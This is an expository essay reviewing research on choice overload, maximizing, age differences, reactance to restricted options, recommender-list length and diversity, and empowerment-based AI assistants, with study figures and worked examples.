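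Some findings suggest that feelings matter as well as effort. *What Factors are Associated with Age Differences In Intentional Decision Avoidance?* (2025) reports that older people were more likely to avoid making a choice, and more likely to feel better afterwards. People who avoided choices found them more mentally demanding, but this did not explain the age difference. A writing exercise made the choices less demanding but did not make people less likely to avoid them.

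This fits socioemotional selectivity theory, but avoiding a decision is different from wanting a short list. Other theories about motivation might also predict this result, and *Aging and Economic Preferences* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the theories apart. A more direct test would be to change how much time people feel they have left and then ask them how many options they want.

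Experience looks like a weaker explanation. Someone who knows exactly which jam she likes has a reason to prefer the larger shop, because it is more likely to stock that jam. Chernev had earlier found that people prefer larger sets when their preferences come readily to mind. In the 2008 survey, older people had presumably dealt with far more doctors and hospitals than the students had, yet the age gap was smaller for health care than for everyday purchases.

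Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest another version, in which people learn from experience that striving for the best makes them unhappy. This would explain why older people search less without having lower standards. To test it, researchers would need to follow people through disappointing choices and see whether they search less afterwards.

The hardest explanation to rule out is a cohort effect, meaning a difference between generations rather than an effect of ageing. Reed and colleagues argued against it in 2008 because age correlated at −0.45 with the number of options people wanted even within the older group. But that group included people aged 60 and 94, who were born 34 years apart and grew up with very different shops. A difference between generations could therefore produce both this correlation and the steady decline from 18 to 90. To separate the two explanations, researchers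 would have to question the same people again much later. They could start with the students from 2008, who are now around 40.

### Do older people choose better from a short list?

Reed and colleagues concluded that 55 drug plans may be too many, especially for older adults, who wanted about four. But people can be wrong about how many options are good for them. Maximizers put extra effort into getting large option sets that may leave them no more satisfied, and older people could be making the opposite mistake by wanting too few options.

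Tanius and colleagues tested how well people choose. They randomly gave 192 people a list of either 6 or 24 imaginary drug plans, with each plan's monthly premium, other monthly costs and distance to a pharmacy. There was no time limit. The published averages imply that these shares of people chose the plan the researchers had rated best:

| Age | 6 plans | 24 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 64 | 96% | 77% |
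| 65 to 91 | 81% | 75% |

Both older and younger people chose the best plan less often from the longer list. The drop was smaller among older people, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Older people did not find the task harder than younger people did. These results give no reason to shorten the list for older people in particular.

Across both lists, 86% of the younger group and 78% of the older group chose the best plan. With so few people, the true gap could be from about 2 points in older people's favour to 19 points against them. *Choosing the Right Medicare Prescription Drug Plan* (2011) found that older people did tend to choose worse, possibly because of the strategies they used. It also found that the odds of picking the cheapest plan were a quarter as high with nine plans as with a smaller set. For example, if 80% of people found the cheapest plan in the smaller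 set, only 50% would find it among nine.

In the Los Angeles study, skill with numbers and speed at comparing strings of digits both predicted who chose well, while maximizing scores did not. Age is therefore a rough guide to who needs a simpler choice when health officials or AI designers set defaults.

Some people who missed the "best" plan may not have made a mistake. In the list of 24, the cheapest plan cost $53 a month and had a pharmacy "close" by. Three other plans had a pharmacy "very close", and the cheapest of these cost $65. Someone who has trouble walking could reasonably pay the extra $12.

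People can also miss the best plan more often and still end up with a better one, because a longer list may contain better plans. Suppose an older woman gets six of the 24 plans at random. The cheapest of her six will cost $57.60 a month on average. If she finds it 81% of the time, as the older group did, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, she can expect to pay:

0.81 × $57.60 + 0.19 × $66.40 ≈ $59

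With all 24 plans, she finds the cheapest only 75% of the time, but it costs $53:

0.75 × $53 + 0.25 × $65.50 ≈ $56

She saves about $3 a month by choosing from the longer list. If an expert picked the six plans and included the $53 one, she would pay about $55. So a short list can save her money, but only if whoever draws it up knows which plans to include.

Showing people less information can have a similar drawback. Badham and Hamilton found that people who saw less sometimes made choices that fitted their preferences less well.

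A woman who dreads comparing 24 plans might gladly pay $3 a month to avoid it, and she could be better off. Others may put off the decision entirely. Seven months after the new Medicare drug coverage began, about 4.4 million eligible people had made no choice and had no drug insurance. The number of plans may not have been the reason, since nobody offered a comparable group a shorter list. If it was, a shorter list would have helped them far more than saving a few dollars a month.

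## Who resists having their options restricted?

People who want a short list of options may still object when someone else shortens it. A woman who would be happy to choose from four drug plans might not want an official to remove the other 20. People tend to resist losing an option they thought was theirs, and some resist more readily than others. Even a recommendation can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already prefers.

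### How losing an option can make people want it

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel they are losing a freedom, they experience reactance, an urge to get it back. In one of his examples, which Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) retell in *Reactance to Recommendations*, Mr Smith often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but occasionally putters in his workshop. One Sunday, Mrs Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He now wants to putter in his workshop, although he would probably have chosen golf if she had said nothing.

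*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into four steps. Mr Smith starts with a freedom, because he knows about both options and feels able to take either. His wife's announcement threatens it. The threat arouses reactance, which is unpleasant, and he then tries to restore the freedom, perhaps by heading for the workshop. People also restore a freedom indirectly, for example by encouraging others to do what they no longer can, or they turn on whoever restricted them. The lost option often becomes more attractive too.

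According to the theory, a person who never expected to choose has no freedom to restore. That may be why students in Mumbai liked a pen the experimenter gave them as much as one they had picked.

Brehm found that reactance was stronger when the lost option was attractive and when the restriction seemed personal. An order from a superior provoked more reactance than a shop running out of an ice cream flavour. He also found that reactance grew with the share of options a person lost, though Rosenberg and colleagues note that later evidence for this is sparse.

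### Measuring how readily people resist

Brehm thought of reactance as a passing state, but later psychologists also treated it as a trait. The usual questionnaire is the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which Hong and Faedda shortened to 11 items in 1996. People rate their agreement with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." The items cover emotional responses to restricted choice, resistance to complying, resistance to influence, and reactions to advice and recommendations.

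The total score is fairly reliable, but the four parts are not. Reliability means how consistently people answer items that should measure the same thing, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* cites an American study in which the reliability of the parts ranged from 0.48 to 0.63. The part about advice and recommendations, which matters most for recommender systems, was the least reliable.

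Critics also question what the scale measures. Rosenberg and colleagues report that high scorers do not consistently react more strongly to messages designed to provoke reactance. Higher scores are also associated with anger and depression, so the scale may partly identify people who feel bad in general. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure the reaction itself. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reports a trial with 4,013 participants, who were asked how angry a message made them and how negative their thoughts about it were.

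### When advice backfires

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments on unwanted recommendations with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 130 students read about four granola bars, one of which, C, was tasty and fairly low in calories. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars and said which they would choose.

When the magazine *Health and Fitness* recommended bar C, 71% of students chose it. When the magazine recommended against it, 93% did. Students were much less satisfied with the experience of choosing when the magazine recommended against the bar, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 8.8. Advice from an unknown shopper made no reliable difference, and about 62% of the students who received it chose bar C. The students could easily have ignored the magazine too, but they seem to have felt pressure from an expert that they did not feel from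 a stranger.

In the second experiment, all the advice came from the magazine. When it advised against bar C, 95% of students who thought they might receive the bar they picked chose C, compared with 44% of those who expected a random bar. This fits Brehm's theory, since students who expected a random bar had no real choice to defend.

The last two experiments also measured trait reactance, with the Hong scale. The researchers divided students at the median score. These are the shares who chose the most attractive option:

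| Choice | Trait reactance | Expert recommends it | Expert recommends against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granola bar (119 students) | Low | 63% | 36% |
| | High | 53% | 79% |
| Car (99 students) | Low | 53% | 52% |
| | High | 47% | 92% |

With the granola bars, low scorers tended to follow the advice, while high scorers tended to defy it. Such opposite responses would justify treating people differently, and this pattern is stronger than any found in the experiments on maximizing and the number of options.

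None of the experiments had a group that received no advice, so it is unclear how much high scorers were drawn to an option the expert rejected and how much they were put off one the expert praised. The researchers also did not ask students what they preferred before giving the advice. Because part of the Hong scale is about reactions to advice, its success here may partly mean that people who say they dislike advice do dislike it.

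### Removed, hidden or ranked

Every option remained available in these experiments, but software can interfere more than that. A shopping assistant could remove 45 of the 50 phones Ana is choosing from, hide them behind a button, or list all 50 with its recommendations at the top.

People resist losing options both in the laboratory and outside it. Mazis (1975) describes how the county around Miami banned phosphate laundry detergents in January 1972, leaving shoppers with few popular brands. Residents afterwards rated phosphate detergents more highly than people in Tampa did, where they were still legal. Customers also get annoyed when shops run out of an item. Fitzsimons and Lehmann cite an earlier study in which shoppers were 53% more likely to switch stores when their favourite option was out of stock, and 24% more likely even when the missing option was the last one they would have considered.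 But some shoppers may simply have concluded that the store was badly stocked.

The number of options left also matters. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions, and a supposed AI greyed out some of them. People left with only one action felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people who could choose from two or all six. Feelings of autonomy did not differ reliably between people with two, four and six actions.

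The effect took time to appear. After the first emergency, people who had only one available action rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on a seven-point scale than the other groups did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the fifth, the gap was 0.7 to 1.0 points. A short trial of an assistant that makes all the decisions could therefore miss some of the resentment the assistant will cause.

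Faas and colleagues measured autonomy rather than reactance, and one of their two questions asked whether the available actions were too restrictive, so some difference in the answers was almost guaranteed. In the first nine emergencies, the single action was always right. People with one action saved far more drones, which may have made the restriction easier to accept.

**Hidden options** are the least studied. Brehm's theory implies that people will not react to losing options they never knew about, though they may react if they come to suspect the loss. In *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children*, Gadaire, McGarry and colleagues (2023) gave three children free access to one set of items, kept a second set out of sight, and repeatedly showed them a third set before taking it away. After 60 to 75 days, all three children liked the third set more than before.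 Three children are too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that people may react more strongly to an option they can see but not choose than to one they cannot see.

The children could not retrieve the hidden items, whereas Ana could press a button. The closest parallel is a 1977 experiment in which Brehm and Weintraub put one toy in the open and another behind a transparent barrier. Two-year-old boys went for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high, but showed no preference when they could easily climb over it. An obstacle that is easy to get past may not feel like a restriction.

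People have mixed reactions to **ranked options**. In *Psychological reactance to online recommendation services*, people who tried a hypothetical shopping site were more inclined to use its recommendations if they expected them to be personal, but less inclined if they expected them to threaten their freedom. In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang similarly found that, among 297 people surveyed, those who thought their AI applications acted more autonomously felt a greater threat to their freedom but also found the applications more personalized, which cancelled out the negative effect.

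These studies used different people, tasks and questions, so they do not establish how much worse removal is than hiding or ranking. Ranking is probably the mildest, usually, but an expert warning against a person's favourite may provoke more resistance than quietly removing an option she would never have taken.

### Explanation, consent and a "show all" button

*Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) found that when a green product was the default, meaning people got it unless they picked another, giving a reason for the default reduced reactance and led more people to buy the product. But a reason that relies on authority may not be enough. In the last two granola bar and car experiments, highly reactant students chose against the expert's advice even though the expert clearly had information they lacked.

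Reminding people that they can refuse often helps too. Rosenberg and colleagues describe studies in which a closing line such as "The choice is yours" made health messages less threatening, and others in which it did nothing or backfired, particularly when the message was already gentle. Offering two ways to comply also works better than offering one. People were less resistant to advice on preventing cancer when they could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing, and in the drone experiment a second option restored most of the feeling of autonomy.

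Consent should matter most to people high in trait reactance. The same review describes a study by Soveri and colleagues in which telling people that a COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory rather than voluntary increased reactance only among those who scored high on the trait. Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested only unsolicited advice, so their experiments do not show whether students would have defied an expert they had asked for help.

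A "show all" button gives people their options back, and when it appears may matter. In *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom*, researchers offered German secondary school students one of four records as a present, then made two unavailable, which changed how attractive the students found the records. The change disappeared if the researchers restored the choice immediately, but only weakened if they restored it later. The students may have seen an immediate restoration as part of the same event and so never felt a threat, which would be just as good for a designer. The button should be visible from the start rather than appear after someone complains.

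*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites solid evidence that people are more satisfied when they can control recommendations, even if the recommendations become less accurate. It adds that controls are useless to people who do not know what to adjust. A "show all" button largely avoids this problem, since people only have to know that they want to see more. A direct test would measure trait reactance, then randomly assign people to see a short list, the same list with the button, or the full list in ranked order.

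### Minding the loss of any option

Maximizers may complain about a short list because it might leave out the best option, while reactant people may complain because someone has restricted their choice. Suppose a shop stops selling the ten worst of its 50 phones. If Ana trusts the shop's judgment, she loses nothing as a maximizer, because the best phone is still there. A reactant customer may object anyway, because the shop has decided for him. If the shop had never stocked more than 40 phones, he would have nothing to object to, but Ana might still wonder what other shops had.

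Two studies suggest that the two traits are nonetheless weakly linked. In *Choice as a Meaning-Making Device for Maximizers*, Kokkoris (2020) surveyed 137 students in Austria just after the first COVID-19 lockdown. Those who scored higher on the maximizing scale by Diab and colleagues reported slightly more frustration about restricted shopping (*r* = 0.17), a result of borderline statistical significance. Kokkoris argues that maximizers resent restrictions because they see their choices as part of who they are. Maximizers in the survey did tend to see choice this way (*r* = 0.26), but students who saw it this way were hardly more frustrated than others (*r* = 0.06).

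Kim (2023), in *Maximizers' Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options*, found a correlation of 0.26 between maximizing and resentment of algorithmic recommendations among 151 people. In a second study, 100 people imagined choosing a cheese. Maximizers resented the recommendations more if they were looking for a cheese they would really like, but not if they were only gathering information.

Kim concludes that maximizers are less willing to use algorithms, but the figures do not support this. In the first study, each extra point of maximizing went with a shift of 0.13 towards choosing for oneself because of resentment, and a shift of 0.14 towards the algorithm for other reasons. The sum is practically zero:

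0.13 − 0.14 = −0.01

Among people choosing a cheese to enjoy, maximizers are, if anything, slightly more willing to use the AI by the same calculation. They may dislike being told what to choose but still want any help that could find them the best option.

Neither study used the Hong scale. Both measured reactions to one kind of restriction, and a maximizer could dislike a lockdown only because it kept her from the best product. Even at the larger correlation, the two measures share only about 7% of their variance, so a maximizing score would poorly predict who will resist.

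### Is resistance itself a loss?

Reactance, the resistance people feel when their options are restricted, is unpleasant, so a hedonist counts it as a loss even if the option was worthless. It can also be a sign that something else is wrong. When an expert advised against the best car, highly reactant students rated their satisfaction with choosing at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 7.0 when the expert recommended it. Less reactant students were about equally satisfied either way.

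Reactance can also lead people to choose badly. Mr Smith gives up a round of golf he would have enjoyed, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. But someone who is known to resist may get more say. In an economic model in *Reactance Theory* (2022), one party delegates a decision to another who is better informed but biased and prone to reactance. Reactance could leave the second party better or worse off.

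Resistance is a useful but unreliable sign of what a person values. It suggests that she cares about deciding for herself, which Scanlon would count towards the choice's value to her. It is weaker evidence that she wanted the particular option, because losing an option can make it more attractive. A desire theorist would have to decide whether a desire created by a ban should count as much as one she already had.

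Someone who doesn't resist when software restricts her options may still have lost something. She may not know what it left out. People who repeatedly fail to regain a freedom may also eventually stop feeling reactance and give up, which psychologists call learned helplessness. If autonomy is good in itself, as some objective-list theorists believe, they are worse off than when they were still complaining.

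## Can a recommender system fit its list to the person?

A recommender system can fit a list of films or products to a person's tastes and make it easier to choose from by keeping it short and varied. There is much less evidence that it can usefully fit the list to whether the person is a maximizer or a satisficer. The two groups have mostly browsed and chosen from recommendations similarly, so it is hard to tell them apart by their clicks.

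### What designers can change

Suppose Ana and Ben each open an app with 4,000 films. Its designers must decide how many to show and in what order. They can include only the closest matches to a person's tastes or mix in weaker ones, and they can favour similar films or varied ones. They can also let people adjust the list, for example by rating films, setting filters or typing what they are in the mood for.

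Changing a list's length, the closeness of its matches or its variety usually changes at least one of the others. Lengthening a list adds weaker matches, because the best ones are already on it. A list of very close matches tends to be narrow. If Ana has rated heist films highly, for example, the system will predict that she likes most other heist films too.

*Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022) points out that the usual measure of a list's diversity depends only on how alike the items are, not on their order. A list gets the same score whether its five heist films are together at the top or scattered throughout. But a satisficer, who stops at the first film he fancies, might see only heist films in the first case and a good mixture in the second.

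### Longer lists of good films

In 2010, Bollen and colleagues tested the effect of length on 174 students and recent graduates in the Netherlands. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the User Experience of Recommender Systems*, summarise the experiment. Each person rated at least ten films they knew, which allowed the system to predict their ratings of others. They then chose a film to watch from one of three lists:

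- the five films with the highest predicted ratings
- the 20 films with the highest predicted ratings
- the top five plus 15 much weaker films, ranked from 99th to 1,499th

People found a list of the 20 best films more varied than a list of the five best, and therefore more attractive, but also harder to choose from. The two effects cancelled out, and satisfaction with the chosen film did not differ reliably between the lists. But with about 58 people per list, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation.

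The list with 15 weak films was less attractive than the five best films alone. But people who chose from it were more satisfied than its attractiveness and difficulty would predict. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that choosing a good film is easier to justify when the list also includes poor ones. If so, a company could make its recommendations look better by adding poor films instead of finding better ones.

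The length of a recommendation list can also affect sales. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports an experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retailer. As the retailer recommended more products, the chance that a customer bought any of them first rose and then fell. Up to 64% of the fall came from people who did not click on any product. The length of the list may have put them off at a glance. Long lists are supposed to hurt maximizers by tiring them as they compare product pages, but these customers opened no product pages.

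### Spreading a list out

Good options can be hard to choose between because they are so alike. In another experiment, Knijnenburg and colleagues varied how alike they were, using a procedure that builds a list one film at a time. It starts with the film that has the highest predicted rating, then scores the others in the user's top 100:

score = *a* × diversity + (1 − *a*) × predicted rating

A film's diversity is higher when its genres overlap less with those already on the list, and *a* sets how much diversity affects its score. The system adds the film with the highest score, recalculates the scores of the rest and repeats this until the list has ten films.

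Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016), in *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, used hidden dimensions of taste instead of genres. These come from matrix factorization, a common method of predicting ratings. It gives every film a position on several dimensions and every user a taste for each dimension, with numbers set to match existing ratings as closely as possible. The dimensions have no names, though one might separate action films from quiet dramas. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the film's position on each dimension by the user's taste for that dimension and adds up the results.

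Suppose there are two dimensions, Ana's taste for each is 1, and her average rating is 3 stars. Her predicted rating for a film is then 3 plus its two positions:

| Film | First dimension | Second dimension | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist film | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Another heist film | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Family drama | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| War film | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

If the app simply showed her the three highest predictions, she would get two heist films that are almost the same. Suppose instead that *a* is 0.5, and that a film's diversity is its average distance from the films already on the list, adding up the gaps on the two dimensions. The first heist film goes on the list. These are the scores for second place:

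- Another heist film: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 4.7 = 2.40
- Family drama: 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.00
- War film: 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.90

The drama comes second. In the next round, the war film scores 3.25 and the remaining heist film 2.70, so the war film comes third. Ana now has three quite different films, and their average predicted rating is 4.67, compared with 4.70 for the three films with the highest predictions.

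Willemsen and colleagues found that people needed less effort to choose from short, diverse lists than from ordinary lists of top predictions, and were just as satisfied with their choices. Saving that effort could matter to Ana if she would otherwise spend half the evening comparing two heist films.

Diversifying by genre had less clear-cut effects. Knijnenburg and colleagues asked 137 people to choose from lists of ten films, with *a* set at 0, 0.5 or 0.9. People did not reliably notice that the diversified lists were more diverse. When they saw a list as diverse, they tended to find it easier to choose from and better suited to their tastes. The clearest benefit was for a list of generally popular films, which seemed to suit people better once diversified, even though the predicted ratings were lower.

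Genre is a crude guide to how alike two films are. *Exploiting LLMs to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, by Yilmaz, Cankaya and colleagues, uses similarity scores from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in similar diversification procedures. It also uses such scores to measure how diverse the resulting lists are. This is a sensible technical improvement, but it cannot show that users notice the extra variety, which was the weak point of the genre experiment.

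Rearranging the page seems to make little difference. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, Starke, Sedkowska and colleagues had 150 people choose recipes from a single list, a grid or several shorter lists. The layouts did not differ in how hard people found it to choose or how satisfied they were.

### Adjusting the system to its user

People may differ in how much variety they want. Wu, Chen and He proposed in 2013 that a system could use personality to set the diversity of a list. In *Adaptive Multi-attribute Diversity for Recommender Systems*, Di Noia, Rosati and colleagues instead estimate how inclined each user is to pick diverse items, and reorder the top predictions to match. A user who has watched a bit of everything will get a wide-ranging list. That doesn't make the list suited to satisficers, because a person can like variety and still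 want the best option.

Coba and colleagues note that few studies of recommender systems have considered maximizing. One that did offers some support for adjusting the system to the trait. In *Each to his own*, Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen (2011) compared five ways of interacting with a system that recommended energy-saving measures. Most people, especially experts, were most satisfied with a version that combined their stated preferences with preferences inferred from their behaviour. Novices and maximizers seemed to do better with a plain list of the most popular measures.

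Maximizers may take popularity as a sign of quality. They compare themselves with others more than satisficers do, and the job-hunting maximizers relied more on rankings of top companies. The result is still surprising, because someone who wants the best option for herself might be expected to want more than other people's favourites.

The energy experiment found few other differences between maximizers and satisficers. According to *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers* (Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach, 2018), the two groups felt equally in control and rated the system as equally effective, but maximizers were more satisfied with what they chose, the opposite of the usual pattern. The paper also describes a study of diversified lists in which maximizing did not affect how attractive people found the recommendations or how hard they found it to choose.

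For their own experiment, Jugovac and colleagues recorded what people did as well as what they said. Ninety people each chose three hotels for fictional travellers. They started with ten recommendations in each city and could load up to 40. Afterwards they filled in the Maximization Scale, and the researchers divided them at the median score. These are the averages for each choice:

| | Satisficers | Maximizers |
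|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Requests for details of a hotel | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Explanations opened | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Extra pages of hotels loaded | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Position of the chosen hotel | 6.3 | 6.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. About a quarter of all participants took the first hotel. Jugovac and colleagues suggest that maximizers trusted the ranking and assumed that no better hotel was further down the list. If that is right, a good ranking could spare Ana much of the searching she would otherwise feel obliged to do.

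The result has other possible explanations. People may care less about finding the best hotel for an invented stranger than for themselves. More than half of the 243 people who began the experiment did not finish it, and those who found choosing most tiresome may have been the most likely to leave. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

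Maximizers and satisficers did differ in how they rated the explanations. Both groups tended to prefer a summary of a hotel's pros and cons. Maximizers rated this summary 5.7 out of 7 for transparency, compared with 4.7 for an explanation based on similar users' ratings, but the gap was not reliable among satisficers. Making options easier to compare may therefore help maximizers, even if no options are removed.

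### Can a system tell who is a maximizer?

The simplest way to find out whether someone is a maximizer is to ask, and the short form of the Maximization Scale has only six items. But people who maximize in one kind of choice often don't in another, so one question about how users like to choose films would probably be more useful to a film app than the scale.

A company could also try to infer the trait from behaviour, such as how far people scroll, how many items they compare, and whether they reopen the same page or return what they buy. The hotel experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate this might be. Relative to how much people varied, the groups differed most in the extra pages they loaded, with an average of 1.06 for maximizers and 0.78 for satisficers, and a standard deviation of 1.23. If the numbers followed a bell curve, classing everyone above the midpoint between those averages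 as a maximizer would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gap between the groups may also be due to chance.

Behaviour was somewhat more informative in the card game at Ohio State University, where alternative search correlated 0.32 with the number of cards people drew. By a similar calculation, predicting from the number of cards whether someone was above or below average in alternative search would be correct about 60% of the time. A company that watched the same person make dozens of choices could do better, if that person chose consistently.

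Guesses this poor would waste most of the benefit of fitting lists to people. Take the invented chocolate shop, where satisficers rate their satisfaction at 6.0 with 30 chocolates and 5.5 with six, while maximizers rate theirs at 5.0 and 5.5. If half the customers are maximizers, average satisfaction depends on how well the shop can identify them:

| How the shop decides | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
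| Everyone gets the same set | 5.50 |
| It guesses right 55% of the time | 5.525 |
| It guesses right 60% of the time | 5.55 |
| It always knows | 5.75 |

At 55%, the shop gets only a tenth of the possible gain. The invented difference between maximizers and satisficers is also much larger than the one Moser and colleagues estimated with real chocolate shoppers.

Browsing is also an ambiguous sign of maximizing. Someone who scrolls for 20 minutes may want the best film, but she may also be indecisive, enjoy scrolling or dislike the films she is shown. Jugovac and colleagues cite research in which more people behaved like maximizers when they could save items to a shortlist, so the same person could look like a maximizer in one app and a satisficer in another.

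### What clicks leave out

A click shows only that something about an item caught a person's attention, perhaps just its place at the top of the list. Clicks are still a tempting measure of success because companies can record huge numbers of them cheaply. If Ana opens 30 films because she cannot decide, an app that measures success by clicks will rate her evening as very successful.

Clicks also depend on what the system has already shown. In a trial at the BBC, 58 people each used three versions of a recommender system. One based its recommendations on users' clicks, another on their ratings, and the third showed everyone the most popular programmes. Both personalised versions did better than the popular list, but users found only the ratings version more varied than the popular list.

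Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that the clicks version may have pigeonholed people. If the system shows Ben mostly crime dramas, he will click mostly on crime dramas, so he will seem to want more of them. In the ratings version, he can break this cycle by giving a crime drama a low rating. The researchers propose starting with clicks, which require no effort from a new user, and giving ratings more weight once the recommendations begin to narrow.

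Other measures of success have gaps as well:

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicted ratings | Whether the list as a whole is easy to choose from |
| Purchases | Whether the buyer would have preferred something else |
| Satisfaction just after choosing | What the film or product turned out to be like |
| Returns | Regret that the buyer does nothing about |
| Ratings after use | The time and worry that choosing took |

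The gaps matter particularly for maximizers, who may end up with a better product after a less pleasant search.

### Telling the system what you want

A person can now tell an assistant based on a language model that she wants something decent within a minute, or that she wants the best and would like to see the runners-up. The system then has less need to guess her decision-making style from her scrolling. She can also maximize when choosing a camera and satisfice when choosing a film.

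It is less certain whether thorough searchers like such assistants. In a recent master's thesis, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, Khodakov randomly assigned 28 people, mostly students, to use either a chatbot running the model Grok 4.3 or the search engine DuckDuckGo. They had to find a former student's thesis and identify from photographs what was wrong with some apples.

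Chatbot users were more satisfied with the search than search engine users, rating it 4.3 out of 7 compared with 3.4 on the first task and 5.1 compared with 3.3 on the second. They visited fewer than two outside websites per task on average, while search engine users visited more than eight. The chatbot's advantage was clear among people who scored low on alternative search, but not reliable among those who scored high. The maximization goal made no reliable difference.

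Khodakov concludes that the advantage disappeared among thorough searchers, perhaps because they like to see and compare the alternatives. The published tests imply that it was still about half as large as among people who search little, so it would be safer to say that it shrank. DuckDuckGo also could not search by image, which put its users at a disadvantage on the apple task. Both tasks had right answers, so they were more like looking up facts than choosing a film.

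The thesis illustrates why satisfaction alone is a poor measure of success. Its 28 participants gave only five correct answers in total, four with the chatbot and one with the search engine. Most of those who enjoyed using the chatbot failed both tasks.

Other designs give people controls instead of a conversation. In an experiment that Knijnenburg describes in *User Experience of Recommender Systems*, people could change how much weight the system gave to particular friends and items, or see how these led to its recommendations. Each feature made people feel more satisfied and more in control.

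A setting for variety would work similarly. Ana could widen her list when she felt like comparing and narrow it when she was tired, and nobody would have to estimate how much of a maximizer she is.

### Are people better off later?

Hutmacher and Appel (2022), in *The Psychology of Personalization*, reviewed research on news feeds and websites, music streaming and online dating. They concluded that personalisation can reduce choice overload, but may endanger well-being when people cannot see how it works or take an active part in it. This is a reason to tell users when a system adjusts their lists to a supposed trait, and to let them correct the system's assumption.

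None of the experiments described here shows that fitting a list to a person's level of maximizing improves their well-being later. In the film experiments, people reported how satisfied they were just after choosing, before they could have watched anything or had much time to regret the choice.

A convincing trial would randomly give each person an ordinary list, a list fitted to their own maximizing score, or a list fitted to a stranger's score, without telling them which. Researchers would ask about regret and well-being over the following months. The stranger's list would control for novelty, since any change from the ordinary list might please people for a while. If lists fitted to people's own scores did no better than lists fitted to strangers' scores, knowing who was a maximizer would not have improved the recommendations.

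## Should an AI that expands people's options adjust to the person?

An AI should probably adjust to the person, but mainly by letting people set how many options they see rather than by guessing whether they are maximizers. It can also adjust to how accurately someone chooses, which is easier to observe than personality. But people who choose accurately may still hate choosing, and an AI that tries to infer how people feel about choosing from their personality, age or culture will often be wrong.

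Some AI researchers have built assistants that aim only to put more outcomes within a person's reach, which is called an empowerment objective. Unlike recommender systems, these assistants don't try to predict what the person wants.

### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that operates the doors in a building. If the robot wrongly guesses that Ana is heading for door B and opens only that one, she cannot get through door C. It does better to open both. Opening door A too wouldn't help because she can't fit through it, and neither would opening door D, which leads to the same place as C.

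The robot therefore needs to count the different results that Ana's own actions can bring about. The usual measure, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*) = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

Here *A* is what the person does and *S* is the resulting state of the world. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the result before we know what she does, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference, *I*, is the information her actions carry about the result, in bits. Empowerment is the maximum value of *I* across all probability distributions over her possible actions.

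If Ana can get whichever of 50 phones she orders, her empowerment is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. With five phones, it is about 2.3 bits. If the shop sends a random phone no matter which one she orders, her empowerment is zero.

Du and colleagues compared maximizing empowerment with guessing the person's goal. In one simulation, four blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant guessed and treated every square as a possible goal, the person reached the right square in only 50% of trials, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto it. When the assistant maximized empowerment, the person reached it every time. But with only two possible goals, guessing also worked every time and took about half as many steps. Maximizing empowerment is therefore most useful when an assistant cannot easily find out what someone wants.

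### From a moon lander to a coding assistant

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a video game in which they landed a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot that could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one also designed to increase their empowerment. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing, because landing removes options that hovering keeps open.

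Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used the information a person's actual behaviour carries rather than the most it could carry. They tested this in a cooking game with simulated cooks. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 when it used the earlier method.

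They also proved that, under certain assumptions, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for a person's average reward. One of these assumptions, that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes, is unrealistic. The researchers point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

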